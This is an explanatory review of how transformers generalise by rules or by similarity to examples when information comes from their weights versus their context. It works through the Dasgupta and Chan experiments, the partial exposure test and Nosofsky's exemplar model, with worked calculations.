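# Rule-based and exemplar-based generalisation in transformers: knowledge in the weights against examples in the context

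## Two places a transformer can get information from

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of items and predicts what comes next. The large language models behind today's chatbots are transformers. When such a model answers a question, it can draw on its weights, the numbers set during training, or on the text the user has just supplied. The same fact or set of examples can be in either place, and since 2022 researchers have studied whether transformers generalise differently from the two sources, and if so, how.

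### What goes in and what comes out

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for machine translation. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. The first step turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, and a last step produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To write text, a program picks a token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. The input doesn't have to be text, and researchers who want a clean experiment often feed in images or artificial vectors, each followed by a label, and read off the label that the network predicts for the last one.

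The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine what each layer does to the vectors. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, has 175 billion of them. A model's weights start out random. In training, a program runs the network on a sequence, compares the prediction with what came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the right answer more probable. It repeats this many thousands of times. The developer then freezes the weights, and people use the frozen model.

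The prompt is the text given to a model at the time of use, such as an instruction, a document, a few worked examples or a question. "Context" is the general word for the items a model can use when it makes a prediction, and a model's context window is the most it can process at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, enough for about 10 to 100 examples of a typical task. Windows have since grown enough that Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, could put all or a large part of a training set into a single prompt.

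Attention connects the end of the prompt with what came before it. The literature calls the last item, which awaits an answer, the query. The network computes a vector from the query and compares it with a "key" computed from each earlier item. It also computes a "value" vector from each of these items and takes a weighted average of the values, giving more weight to items whose keys match better. The average feeds into the next step of the computation. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in what Vaswani and colleagues call heads. Each head has its own learned way of computing keys and values, so different heads can match items on different properties.

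Training determines which items attention treats as a match, so no answer comes from the context alone. The weights do the processing in both cases, and the distinction is whether the particular information, such as what a word means or which label goes with a picture, is in the weights or in the context.

### One word, learned twice

Suppose a developer wants a model to use an invented word, "dovel", for a certain kind of vessel.

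She could write a few thousand sentences about dovels and train the model on them for several thousand steps. Each step changes the weights a little, until "dovel" raises the probability of the right continuations. A user can then ask about dovels and get a sensible answer. This is called in-weights learning, because training changes the model's weights so that the information is available without being in the prompt.

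A user can also give a transformer information in the prompt, without changing its weights. For example, the prompt might say that a blue cup with two handles is a dovel, a blue jug with two handles is a dovel, and a red cup with one handle is not a dovel, then ask about another vessel. If the model answers from those examples, it is doing in-context learning, which means using examples or facts in the prompt to answer a query while its parameters stay the same. Once the examples are removed, the model again has no information about what the word means. Chlon and Huang (2026) write in *When Thoughts Become Memory* that the frozen model recomputes its state for the context each time it runs.

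Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) drew this contrast in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* and showed how to tell which source a model has used. To test the weights, they asked for the label of an item from training that did not appear in the context. To test the context, they used items not seen in training and reassigned the labels at random for every sequence, so the weights could not supply the answer.

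In-weights learning is usually slow. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and found that they learned individual words gradually, with no sign of the acceleration seen in children. Exposure seems to matter for the largest models too. *KoAGE* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71% on expert-recorded Korean words first attested in 2020 and 41% on those from 2024. Across five recent models, accuracy rose with both a word's age and its number of mentions in a text corpus, although that count is only a stand-in for exposure during training. By contrast, a single definition in the prompt can be enough for a model to use a new word in a sentence, as Brown and colleagues reported for GPT-3 in 2020.

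O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues ran a version of the dovel comparison on real models in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026). One of their invented facts is that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained this fact into the weights of one copy of a model and put it in the prompt of an untouched copy, then asked both the same questions, such as how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid.

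Some methods fall between the two. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) freezes the whole network and trains only the vector that stands for a new word. This is still in-weights learning by the definition above, since training changes a parameter, but the change is tiny and the model's other behaviour stays the same. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) combines the two sources by training models on many small exercises in learning a new word from a few usage examples. This training stores a better ability to use the context in the weights, while the meaning of any particular new word still comes from the prompt.

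### Training from scratch, pretraining and finetuning

"Learned in training" covers three rather different situations, and the evidence on generalisation comes from all of them.

A researcher who trains a model from scratch starts with random weights and controls all of the training data, though such models are small by today's standards. Chan and colleagues trained models this way on handwritten characters from many alphabets, so they could decide how often each character appeared and whether its label stayed fixed.

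Pretraining also starts from random weights, but it produces a general language model by training on an enormous body of text to predict the next token. The ability to learn from the prompt emerges during pretraining, although nobody designs pretraining to teach it. Experimenters have less control at this scale because outsiders rarely know what the training text contained or in what form, which is why many experiments use nonsense words.

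Finetuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Brown and colleagues say a task usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Lampinen and colleagues needed 200 to 1,000 training steps for sets of invented facts. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compare a finetuned model to a student taking a closed-book exam and a prompted model to a student taking an open-book exam.

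Unlike training from scratch, finetuning changes weights that already hold a language model, as Chlon and Huang point out. What the model learns from finetuning therefore depends on what it had learned before. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes the same finetuning applied to snapshots of one model at different points in its pretraining. Training on insecure code made some snapshots more likely to misbehave on unrelated questions and others slightly less likely. A result about the weights of a small model trained from scratch may not carry over to a finetuned chatbot.

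The published comparisons disagree. Lampinen and colleagues found that models often draw more flexible inferences from facts in the prompt than from the same facts after finetuning. Ghosh and colleagues, who used artificial languages made of digits and other symbols, found that finetuning did better than in-context learning on test strings from the training language, and that the two did equally well on strings from other languages. They attribute much of the earlier disagreement to unequal conditions, such as different model sizes, different numbers of examples, or finetuning that stopped after a single pass through the data. Some of it probably also arises because people mean different things by "generalise". Reversing a statement, continuing a pattern and sorting a new object into a category are different tasks, and a model could be good at one and poor at another.

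### Why the examples never settle the answer

The three lines about dovels can't settle whether a red cup with two handles is a dovel, because they fit three meanings of the word. The cup is a dovel if the word means a vessel with two handles, but not if it means a blue vessel or a blue vessel with two handles.

This problem is general. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that infinitely many functions match any given dataset, and that most of them are useless because they memorise the data and go wrong everywhere else. A learner therefore needs something other than the data to choose between them. In a 1980 paper, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this "bias", which he defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). It is now usually called inductive bias,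 meaning a learner's tendency to prefer one of several generalisations that fit its data equally well. The term is not a criticism, since a learner without any inductive bias could only repeat its examples.

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) lists three sources of inductive bias: the architecture, the training algorithm and the training data. This list applies fairly directly to in-weights learning, but less directly to in-context learning, because no training algorithm runs while the model processes a prompt. Any preference the model shows between "two handles" and "blue" must come from its architecture or its earlier training. The inductive bias of in-context learning is therefore partly learned, and two models with the same architecture could differ in it because their training data differed.

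A model's inductive bias shows only when new cases differ from the old ones. If every vessel in a shop is either blue with two handles or red with one, a model that classifies by colour will always agree with one that classifies by number of handles. The two will disagree on a red cup with two handles. Inputs that differ systematically from those a model was trained on or shown are called out-of-distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the examples of a medical model moved to another hospital, a vision system with a new camera, and a language model that encounters new laws or new styles of prompt.

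The same work distinguishes several kinds of change, including covariate shift and concept shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same, as when customers start to ask about teapots. In concept shift, the right answer changes, as when potters begin to call one-handled cups dovels too. A good inductive bias can help a model with questions about teapots, but the model can learn about a change in usage only from new training or from its prompt.

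A claim that a model "generalises out of distribution from context" could mean that it handles an item that is new relative to the prompt but familiar from pretraining, like the red cup, or that it handles a task that is itself new. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) uses "out of distribution" in the second sense.

Language models still have trouble with unfamiliar inputs. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), they tolerate mild shifts fairly well, but their performance tends to drop abruptly under severe ones, such as a switch to another language or to highly specialised jargon. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, call modern language models brittle on data unlike their training data.

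### The 2022 finding, and the choice it bears on

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found that small transformers trained from scratch used rule-based generalisation for information in their weights, classifying a new item by the fewest features that explain the known labels. For information in the context, the same kind of model used exemplar-based generalisation, classifying a new item by its overall similarity to the known examples. Large language models, however, generalised from their prompts partly by rules, and larger models did so more.

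The exception covers only half of the comparison, because Chan and colleagues did not test how the language models generalise from their weights. That would have required controlling the training data and retraining at large scale.

The answer matters when deciding whether to finetune a model on examples or paste them into a prompt. Suppose an insurer has two hundred past decisions on claims. Both methods may do well on new claims much like the old ones, but the choice matters more when a claim combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way. If only the date of the policy should count, the insurer wants a model that ignores everything else, including the coincidence that most of the rejected claims came from one town. If the decisions rested on many small, unwritten considerations, resemblance to past cases is probably the safer guide. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that similarity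 is useful when there is too little data to support a rule, while sparse rules may protect a model from chance correlations in large, noisy datasets.

The choice also depends on cost, later training and the amount of data. Ghosh and colleagues note that finetuning costs more in advance, while prompting costs more at every use. O'Neill and colleagues found that facts written into the weights can become unusable after further training. When the task was to predict air pressure on a wing section, Chlon and Huang's statistical test favoured a model trained on the data when there were 128 designs. With 32 designs, it favoured a model that read them as context in two runs out of three. Their test measures how well each method predicts held-out cases, which is often what a developer wants to know. It doesn't show which features a model relied on, and two models with the same score on familiar cases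 can still give different answers about the red cup.

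## What counts as a rule and what counts as similarity to examples

The terms "rule-based" and "exemplar-based" come from research in cognitive psychology on how people sort things into categories. An exemplar is a remembered example. Someone might learn that a blue cup with two handles is a "dovel" and a red cup with one handle isn't, and then see a red cup with two handles. If they use the rule "two handles", they will call it a dovel. If they go by overall resemblance, they can't decide so easily, because the new cup is as similar to the first cup as it is to the second.

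In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) turned this contrast into a test for machine learning systems. For the idea of classifying by similarity to exemplars, they cite Shepard and Chang's 1963 paper on how people learn classifications.

### How people classify

In *Similarity and rules*, Hahn and Chater (1998) describe how classifying by a rule differs from classifying by similarity to examples. Suppose someone meets a large, brown, furry animal that barks. They could apply the rule that anything furry that barks is a dog. The animal either meets both conditions or it doesn't, and its size and colour are irrelevant. They could instead recall the most similar animal they have met and classify the new one as the same kind of animal. This match can be partial, and every feature they remember can count towards it.

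People seem to use both rules and similarity. In a 1989 study, Lance Rips told participants about a bird that toxic waste had made to look like an insect. It could still mate with others of its kind, and its offspring looked like ordinary birds. Participants still called it a bird, so breeding outweighed appearance. In 1991, Allen and Brooks found that resemblance can interfere with applying a rule. They gave people a rule that always sorted invented animals correctly, then showed them new animals. People were slower and made more mistakes with animals that were not typical of their category.

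Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021), in *How do we generalize?*, describe a 2012 experiment by Casale and colleagues that separates rules from learned associations. People learned to give one response to some lines and a different response to others, then saw lines from a new range. They carried over what they had learned when the rule separating the two groups was easy to put into words, but not when it was hard to put into words. Taylor and colleagues find such results compelling, though they note that some researchers still doubt that people have a separate mechanism for rules.

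Dasgupta and colleagues treat rules and exemplars as the two ends of a continuum, running from decisions that use very few features to decisions that use all of them. They take this view from the psychologist Emmanuel Pothos, whose 2005 proposal drew immediate objections from other psychologists. Dominey (2005), in *The discontinuity between rules and similarity*, objected that Pothos had not shown that a single mechanism, such as a neural network, could cover the whole range. Bailey (2005), in *Rules work on one representation; similarity compares two representations*, argued that the two processes differ in kind, because applying a rule mostly means examining the new item, while judging similarity means comparing it with another item. Hampton (2005), in *Rules and similarity*, rejected the dichotomy. He thought the idea of a rule explains little unless it is restricted to beliefs that people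 hold explicitly, can share, and use to justify their actions.

A behavioural test can leave this dispute open, because an experimenter can measure how many features affect a model's answers without knowing whether one mechanism or two produced them. In such a test, "rule-based" means much less than it does for Hampton, and it does not imply that the model holds a belief it could state.

### Putting a number on similarity

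The generalised context model is an exemplar theory precise enough to use in calculations. *The generalized context model* (2012) illustrates the theory's main assumption with an example in which people store individual birds in memory and classify a new animal by its similarity to them.

In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Nosofsky calculates the probability that a person puts an item in a given category. The calculation adds up the item's similarity to every stored example of that category, then divides by the item's summed similarity to the stored examples of all the categories. An example that the person saw twice counts twice.

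Similarity falls off exponentially with distance, so two items at distance d have similarity e^(−d). In the simplest version, each feature on which two items differ adds the same distance D. Each mismatch then multiplies similarity by a fixed factor s = e^(−D), which is between 0 and 1, so an example that differs on m features has similarity e^(−mD) = s^m. Because the factors multiply, two items are highly similar only if they match on every feature.

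Nosofsky applied this version to data that Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth had published in 1977. Their participants learned to assign descriptions of people to two clubs, using age, education and marital status. Afterwards, participants most confidently classified the prototypes, which had all the typical features of a club, even though they had never seen them. They were surest of recognising some of the descriptions they had seen most often. Nosofsky showed that stored examples were enough to explain these results, although other psychologists had concluded that people must also store abstract information about a category. With one fitted number, D = 2.12, the model's predictions had a rank correlation of .95 with the classification ratings and .94 with the recognition ratings. That value of D makes s about 0.12, so a single mismatch removes almost nine-tenths of the similarity.

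### Three ways to train on coloured shapes

A learner can also prefer some features to others for reasons unrelated to rules. For example, people tend to give objects of the same shape the same name even when their colours differ, which psychologists call the shape bias. Dasgupta and colleagues call any such preference "feature-level bias". This is separate from exemplar bias, since a person could apply a rule about shape or compare whole objects while giving more weight to their shape. An experimenter who tested only whether a learner went by colour could not tell a learner that finds colour easy from one that has worked out that only colour matters.

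To distinguish these, Dasgupta and colleagues train the same kind of learner separately under three conditions and give it the same test each time. In their illustration, green objects are "daxes" and purple objects are "feps". Colour is the discriminant, meaning the feature that determines the label, and shape is a distractor. The test item is a green circle, which never appears in training.

| Condition | Training examples | Rule learner's answer | Exemplar learner's answer |
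|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond is a dax; purple circle is a fep | Either, with equal probability | Either, with equal probability |
| Zero shot | Green diamond is a dax; purple diamond is a fep | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond is a dax; purple diamond and purple circle are feps | Dax | Either, with equal probability |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the label equally well. Neither rule-based nor exemplar-based learning favours one over the other, so a consistent choice reveals a feature-level bias. Most people would probably say "fep" here because of the shape bias.

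The examples in the zero-shot condition include no circles. A rule learner has seen that colour separates the labels, so it labels the green circle "dax". An exemplar learner gives the same answer, because the green circle shares its colour with the green diamond and nothing with the purple one. This condition therefore doesn't distinguish the two learners, but it shows whether a learner has picked up the discriminant and can handle a shape it has never seen.

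Partial exposure adds the purple circle. A rule learner has now seen both a diamond and a circle labelled "fep", which is direct evidence that shape doesn't matter, and it still answers "dax". An exemplar learner is undecided because the green circle matches the green diamond in colour and the purple circle in shape.

Dasgupta and colleagues derive two measures from these conditions. Accuracy here is the share of test items that the model labels according to the discriminant.

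feature-level bias = accuracy in cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar bias = accuracy in zero shot − accuracy in partial exposure

A feature-level bias of 0.5 means the learner always follows the discriminant, and −0.5 means it always follows the distractor. An exemplar bias of zero indicates rule-based generalisation. An ideal exemplar learner would score 1 in zero shot and 0.5 in partial exposure, which gives an exemplar bias of 0.5.

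The same conditions also give a measure of rule-basedness, which is how much more often a learner follows the discriminant after partial exposure than after cue conflict. An ideal rule learner has an exemplar bias of 0 and a rule-basedness of 0.5, while an ideal exemplar learner has an exemplar bias of 0.5 and a rule-basedness of 0. Real networks, however, can score well above zero on both, because the measures use different baselines.

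### What an exemplar learner would actually answer

The prediction that an exemplar learner will be exactly undecided depends on how the learner adds up similarity. Nosofsky's formula gives slightly different numbers. The calculation below is an illustration with invented figures.

Write A for purple and B for green, and X for circle and W for diamond. The learner has seen AX and AW with label 1 ("fep") and BW with label 2 ("dax"). The query is BX, the green circle. It differs from AX only in colour, from BW only in shape, and from AW in both. Its similarities to the three examples are therefore s, s and s², and

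probability of label 2 = s / (s + s + s²) = 1 / (2 + s).

With s = 0.2, the result is 0.45. It is below one half because AW adds a little to the total for label 1, even though AW shares no feature with the query.

Now suppose the learner sees BW twice, so that both labels are equally frequent. The probability becomes

2s / (2s + s + s²) = 2 / (3 + s),

which is 0.625 when s = 0.2. This is the more relevant case, because Dasgupta and colleagues balance the labels in their experiments. Green diamonds make up half of the partial-exposure training data, and purple diamonds and purple circles make up a quarter each.

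An exemplar learner has to work differently to get exactly 50%, for example by comparing the query with only the closest example of each label. AX and BW are then equally close to the query, however often each appeared.

This affects how to read a score. A summed-similarity learner that chose labels in proportion to these probabilities would follow the discriminant 62.5% of the time after balanced partial exposure, without using a rule. In zero shot the formula gives 1/(1 + s), or 0.83, so its exemplar bias would be only about 0.21. If it instead always picked the more probable label, it would answer "dax" every time after partial exposure, as a rule learner would, because 2/(3 + s) is above one half for every s below 1. This result depends on repeating one training example. With one copy of each, the learner would never answer "dax", because 1/(2 + s) is always below one half.

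### The same answers from a different mechanism

The calculation so far treats colour and shape alike. Exemplar models in psychology also allow for selective attention, which means giving some features more weight than others. (The attention mechanism in a transformer is something else, despite the name.) Let a mismatch in colour multiply similarity by c and a mismatch in shape multiply it by h. After balanced partial exposure,

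probability of label 2 = 2h / (2h + c + ch).

If the learner ignores shape, then h = 1 and the expression reduces to 1/(1 + c). With c = 0.01, the learner answers "dax" 99% of the time. The zero-shot probability is also 1/(1 + c), so the measured exemplar bias is zero, even though the learner stores every example and classifies the query by comparing it with them.

The cue-conflict condition would expose a learner whose attention was always on colour, because that learner would answer "dax" 99% of the time there too and show a large feature-level bias. But a learner whose attention depends on what it has seen could treat colour and shape equally after cue conflict, and stop attending to shape after seeing a purple diamond and a purple circle with the same label. The condition would not expose this learner, because its answers would be almost the same as a rule learner's in all three conditions.

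In human psychology, Nosofsky and Johansen show that a single exemplar model can account for many results that others had described using rules or prototypes. Their account relies on similarity changing with context, because people shift their attention between dimensions.

Hahn and Chater give an example in which three mechanisms produce identical answers. One person might apply the rule that an animal is a "builder" if it has at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. Another might compare the animal with a typical builder and accept a close enough match. A neural network with a single layer could add up the features and apply a threshold. They would call only the first rule-based, because it alone checks the animal against a stored statement of the rule. They compare behaviour that merely fits a rule to the motion of the planets, which Newton's laws describe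 even though the planets contain no statement of those laws.

By this standard, an ordinary neural network follows neither rules nor similarity, since it does not match its input to a stored rule or a stored example. Hahn and Chater also caution that extrapolation does not prove people are using a rule. If people learn to press a button longer for larger objects, and then press longer still for an object larger than any they have seen, they can't be copying the response to the nearest example. This is strong evidence against similarity to examples, but a very simple network could do the same without a rule.

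Taylor and colleagues likewise warn against inferring a mechanism from successful generalisation. The partial exposure test identifies a pattern of behaviour. When researchers report that a transformer generalises by rules, they mean that irrelevant features had little effect on its answers. Showing how the network produces those answers takes a different kind of evidence.

### Simple models with known properties

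Dasgupta and colleagues first checked their measure on models they could build to be more or less rule-like. The data were points on a plane, where horizontal position determined the label and vertical position was the distractor. The points formed four clusters, one for each combination of horizontal and vertical position, and they held out one cluster for testing. Because the two directions were equivalent apart from the labels, there was no feature-level bias, and accuracy in cue conflict was at chance.

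A linear model, which separates the labels with a straight line, had an exemplar bias of zero. When the researchers added the product of the two positions as an input, so that the model could respond to particular combinations, it showed a clear exemplar bias. A penalty on large weights reduced the bias, and a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero removed it. The bias therefore fell as the model relied on fewer features, as expected if the measure tracks a preference for rules.

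Gaussian processes were at the other end, with a high exemplar bias. A Gaussian process predicts the label of a new point from its similarity to the training points, and its lengthscale determines how far each training point's influence reaches. The bias rose further as the lengthscale became shorter and only close neighbours affected the prediction.

Feedforward neural networks, which pass information through their layers in one direction, were more rule-like than the Gaussian process and less so than the linear model. Exemplar bias rose when a single hidden layer grew from two units to 16, but it did not change further in a network with four layers of four units. The evidence on size is not entirely consistent, because the paper's appendix describes the 16-unit network as having the lowest exemplar bias of all the networks. The difference between linear models and Gaussian processes is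 much better supported than any trend with network size.

Another possible explanation for these results is that the model is sensitive to a correlation between the discriminant and the distractor. Partial exposure creates this correlation, with a coefficient of 0.58. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this explanation by building other training sets with the same coefficient. Accuracy on the test combination was much higher with these sets, so the correlation alone can't explain the drop.

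A limitation of this control is that the alternative sets contain some examples of the test combination. In one set of face photographs, the distractor appeared in 82.5% of the items with one label and 25% of the items with the other, so an eighth of the training data had the combination that partial exposure leaves out. This is unavoidable because, when the labels are balanced and the combination is absent, the correlation coefficient determines all the other proportions. No other training set can therefore keep the correlation at 0.58 without including the combination.

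### Film reviews and faces

In the next experiment, Dasgupta and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, to classify film reviews from the Internet Movie Database as positive or negative. The distractor was the word "film", which appears in about half of the reviews and is equally common in both kinds. They removed one combination of sentiment and word from the training data and tested the network on it.

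In the cue conflict condition, the network gave the label that matched the sentiment in 19.7% of cases, a feature-level bias of about −0.3. One common word was evidently easier to learn than the sentiment of a whole review. In the zero shot condition, where the network had no previous exposure to the word "film", accuracy was 84%. With partial exposure, it fell to 30.1%, which gives an exemplar bias of 0.54.

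That figure probably overstates how exemplar-based the network was. Choosing at random between two equally good matches would lower accuracy only to about 50%, and the further fall to 30.1% is consistent with the network's strong preference for the word. Accuracy was also about 10 points higher than in cue conflict, so the network learned something from the additional reviews about which feature to use. It was slightly rule-like by the measure of rule-basedness.

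The experiment on faces did more to separate the two biases. It used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as "male", "mouth open" and "wearing lipstick". The researchers chose six pairs of attributes and trained image-recognition networks of many sizes, with 30 runs for each configuration. Some attributes were much easier to learn than others. For example, "male" was easier than "high cheekbones", while "mouth open" and "wearing lipstick" were about equally hard.

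Exemplar bias varied with this difference in difficulty, but according to the line that Dasgupta and colleagues fitted to the results, networks would still do worse after partial exposure than in zero shot if neither attribute were easier. The networks did not do significantly better after partial exposure for any pair. Network size made no clear difference, although it had in the experiment with points on a plane.

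Removing training data can help a network that generalises by similarity to examples. The researchers tested how well a small network classified blond men, who are rare in CelebA, when it had seen none in training. When the task was to recognise men, discarding all the blond women from the training data raised accuracy on blond men from 60.2% to 75.1%. When the task was to recognise blond hair, discarding the men with other hair colours raised it from 49.8% to 68.2%. Discarding these photographs helps an exemplar learner because they resemble the test photographs but have the opposite label. It would not help a rule learner, because the rule it had already found would classify them correctly.

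All of these networks learned in their weights and received only the item to classify at test time, yet they still generalised largely by exemplars. Storing information in the weights is therefore not enough to produce rule-based generalisation. If small transformers do generalise by rules from their weights, as Chan and colleagues found, the reason must lie partly in the architecture or the training data. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which properties of a model produce either bias. The choice of measure could also explain some of the difference, since the film-review network looks strongly exemplar-based when compared with the zero-shot baseline but slightly rule-based when compared with cue conflict.

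## The experiment that compared weights and context in small transformers

Dasgupta and colleagues tested only networks that learned in their weights, so they could not test whether the source of the information affects generalisation. Chan and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on artificial stimuli, and compared how they generalised from the same kind of examples when these were learned in the weights and when they were given in the context.

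The experiment used the partial exposure test. In the previous section's notation, AW and AX have label 1, BW has label 2, and the network has to label BX. A rule-based learner answers 2, while an exemplar-based learner is undecided.

### The stimuli and the network

Each stimulus is a list of 64 numbers, with 32 for each of its two features. Each feature has ten classes, such as A and B, and each class has a centroid, a fixed list of 32 numbers. To make an AX stimulus, a program adds random noise with a covariance scale of 0.1 to the centroids of A and X, then joins the results. Neither feature should be easier to learn, since both have the same length and the same noise.

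A stimulus enters the transformer as one token, and its label follows as another. The context consists of twelve stimulus-label pairs, and the query is a stimulus without a label. Training adjusts the weights based only on the network's prediction for the query.

The transformer has 12 layers and an embedding size of 64, so it represents each token as 64 numbers. Training lasts 200,000 steps with 32 sequences per step, using Adam, a standard training algorithm. The learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, rises steadily to 0.0003 over the first 4,000 steps, then falls in proportion to one over the square root of the step number. Chan and colleagues trained ten networks for each experiment, tested them throughout training and averaged the networks' answers over the second half of training. The paper's list of settings doesn't include the number of attention heads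 or the scale of the initial weights, so anyone rebuilding the experiment would have to choose them.

The three experiments differ in what the network trains on:

| Experiment | Context in training | Query in training | Context at test | Label given to BX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Random stimuli that don't help | AW, AX or BW, with fixed labels | Random stimuli that don't help | 2 |
| Context | Three types of stimulus, four examples of each | Another example of one of the three types | AW, AX and BW with their labels | 1 or 2, equally often |
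| Training for rules | AW, AX and BW with their labels | BX, with the label of BW | AW, AX and BW in new sequences | 2 |

### What the networks did

In the weights experiment, each type of stimulus keeps the same label throughout training. The context is irrelevant, so the network can succeed only by storing the labels in its weights. After training, all ten networks gave BX label 2. Chan and colleagues describe this behaviour as fully rule-based.

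For the context experiment, the network first had to learn to read labels from the prompt. Chan and colleagues trained it on sequences with three randomly chosen types of stimulus, each appearing four times, and a query of one of those types. They reassigned the labels at random in every sequence, so remembering a label from an earlier sequence did not help. They then tested the network on partial exposure sequences without changing its weights. It chose label 1 and label 2 equally often for BX.

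An even split could also mean that the network was guessing. To rule this out, Chan and colleagues added two more types of stimulus, CY and CZ, which have label 3 and share neither feature with BX. A network that guessed would choose label 3 a third of the time, whereas one that relied on similarity would choose between 1 and 2. They also included the third label in the weights experiment.

They also showed BW twice as often as any other type. Label 1 covers both AW and AX, so it would otherwise have been twice as common as label 2, and a network might have chosen it for that reason alone. The full test context was AW, AX, BW, BW, CY and CZ, all shown twice in random order.

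However, the previous section showed that repeating BW tips a learner towards label 2 if it adds up the query's similarity to every example. Chan and colleagues report the same pattern of results without the repetition. This fits a network that compares the query with the closest example of each label better than one that adds up all the similarities. But they give no figures for the version without repetition, so the results may have shifted modestly.

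### Whether the few-shot training was neutral

The result for examples in the context depends on what the network learned beforehand. Chan and colleagues argue that the few-shot training "imparts no bias towards either rule-based or exemplar-based generalization", because either strategy solves the training problems. If the context contains GH, SQ and RD and the query is another SQ, a network can find the answer by matching the whole stimulus or only the S.

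This is nearly true, but matching the whole stimulus has a small advantage. Suppose the program draws the three types at random from all 100 combinations of the two features. The first half of the query then identifies the right type in about 83% of sequences. In the rest, another type has the same first half, so a network that ignored the second half would have to guess. A network that could switch to whichever half was unambiguous would succeed in about 98% of sequences, and one that used both halves together would always succeed. Using both halves also reduces the effect of noise, because the network has more numbers to average over.

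A more serious problem is that each label in the few-shot training belongs to only one type of stimulus. In training, the network never sees two types share a label, as AW and AX do in the test. A rule-based learner needs that evidence to work out that the second feature doesn't matter. Both strategies may give the right answers in training, but the network gets millions of exercises in finding a match and none in deciding which feature to ignore, a skill the test could also require.

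A better control, which Chan and colleagues do not report, would train the network on contexts such as AW, AX and BW, but only with queries that repeat one of those types. This would expose the network to labels that cover more than one type without showing it the answer for BX. If it still split its answers evenly, the case for a built-in preference would be much stronger.

The two experiments also differ in the amount of evidence. The network trains on 6.4 million sequences about the same few types of stimulus in the weights experiment, but gets only eight examples, with labels 1 and 2, in the context experiment. Chan and colleagues suggest that similarity is more useful when there is too little data to support a rule, so some of the difference could come from the number of examples. Testing a network after it had learned AW, AX and BW from only a few training steps would help to separate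 this effect from the effect of learning in the weights rather than from context.

### Training a network to follow the rule

In the third experiment, Chan and colleagues used partial exposure sequences for training as well as testing. The correct answer for BX was always the label that BW had in that context. They assigned stimuli and labels at random, so the network could not memorise which label went with a particular stimulus. On new sequences, the network gave the rule-based answer every time in every run.

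Adding layers, attention heads or classes of stimulus did not make in-context generalisation more rule-based after the few-shot training. Chan and colleagues suggest that their networks may still have been too small, or that size matters only in combination with the right training data. They had found that large language models generalise from their prompts partly by rules, and they take the third experiment as support for the idea that rule-like patterns in language are the reason.

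The experiment clearly shows that training can change the answer from an even split to label 2. It is less clear that the network learned to find a rule, because the task as the paper describes it has at least two shortcuts. One is that the first 32 numbers always seem to be the relevant feature, so a network could learn to always ignore the other 32. It would then follow the first feature even in a context that gave no reason to prefer it. A cue-conflict control would reveal this, but Chan and colleagues used that control only for language models.

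The other shortcut doesn't use the query. Labels 1 and 3 each cover two types of stimulus in the context, while the correct label covers only BW, so a network could always choose the label whose examples are all of one type. Mixing in other queries, such as AX and CY, would prevent this strategy from working, and swapping the roles of the two halves from one sequence to the next would do the same for a fixed preference for the first half.

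Other work also finds that training tasks shape what a transformer can do with its context, although these studies test the ability to combine known parts rather than to ignore an irrelevant feature. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes a transformer trained on many small problems that each required new combinations of known parts. It reached near-perfect accuracy on new problems of this kind. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) reports that models trained on several families of mathematical functions struggled to learn combinations of those functions from examples in the prompt. A model trained on a single combination was much more flexible. In *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024), models trained on in-context problems did better on a test of new combinations of commands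 when the context held more examples.

Chan and colleagues call the exemplar-based preference "inherent". "Default" is probably a better word, since the preference appeared after one particular kind of training and disappeared after another. Their evidence comes from a short workshop paper and a single architecture. The stimuli had only two features, one of them relevant, so the experiments can't show what happens when a stimulus has twenty features and most are irrelevant.

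### Why earlier networks looked more exemplar-based

The weights result is surprising because Dasgupta and colleagues found that feedforward networks, which also learned in their weights, generalised in a way that fell between those of rule-based linear models and exemplar-based Gaussian processes. The transformer architecture could explain the discrepancy, but the two studies differ in several other ways.

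A calculation by Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, shows how a learner that relies on similarity can still give the rule-based answer. They analyse kernel models, which predict a label from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. Training sets the weights so that the model labels those examples correctly. Label 1 counts as −1 and label 2 as +1. Identical items have similarity 1, items that share one feature have similarity s, and items that share nothing have similarity 0.

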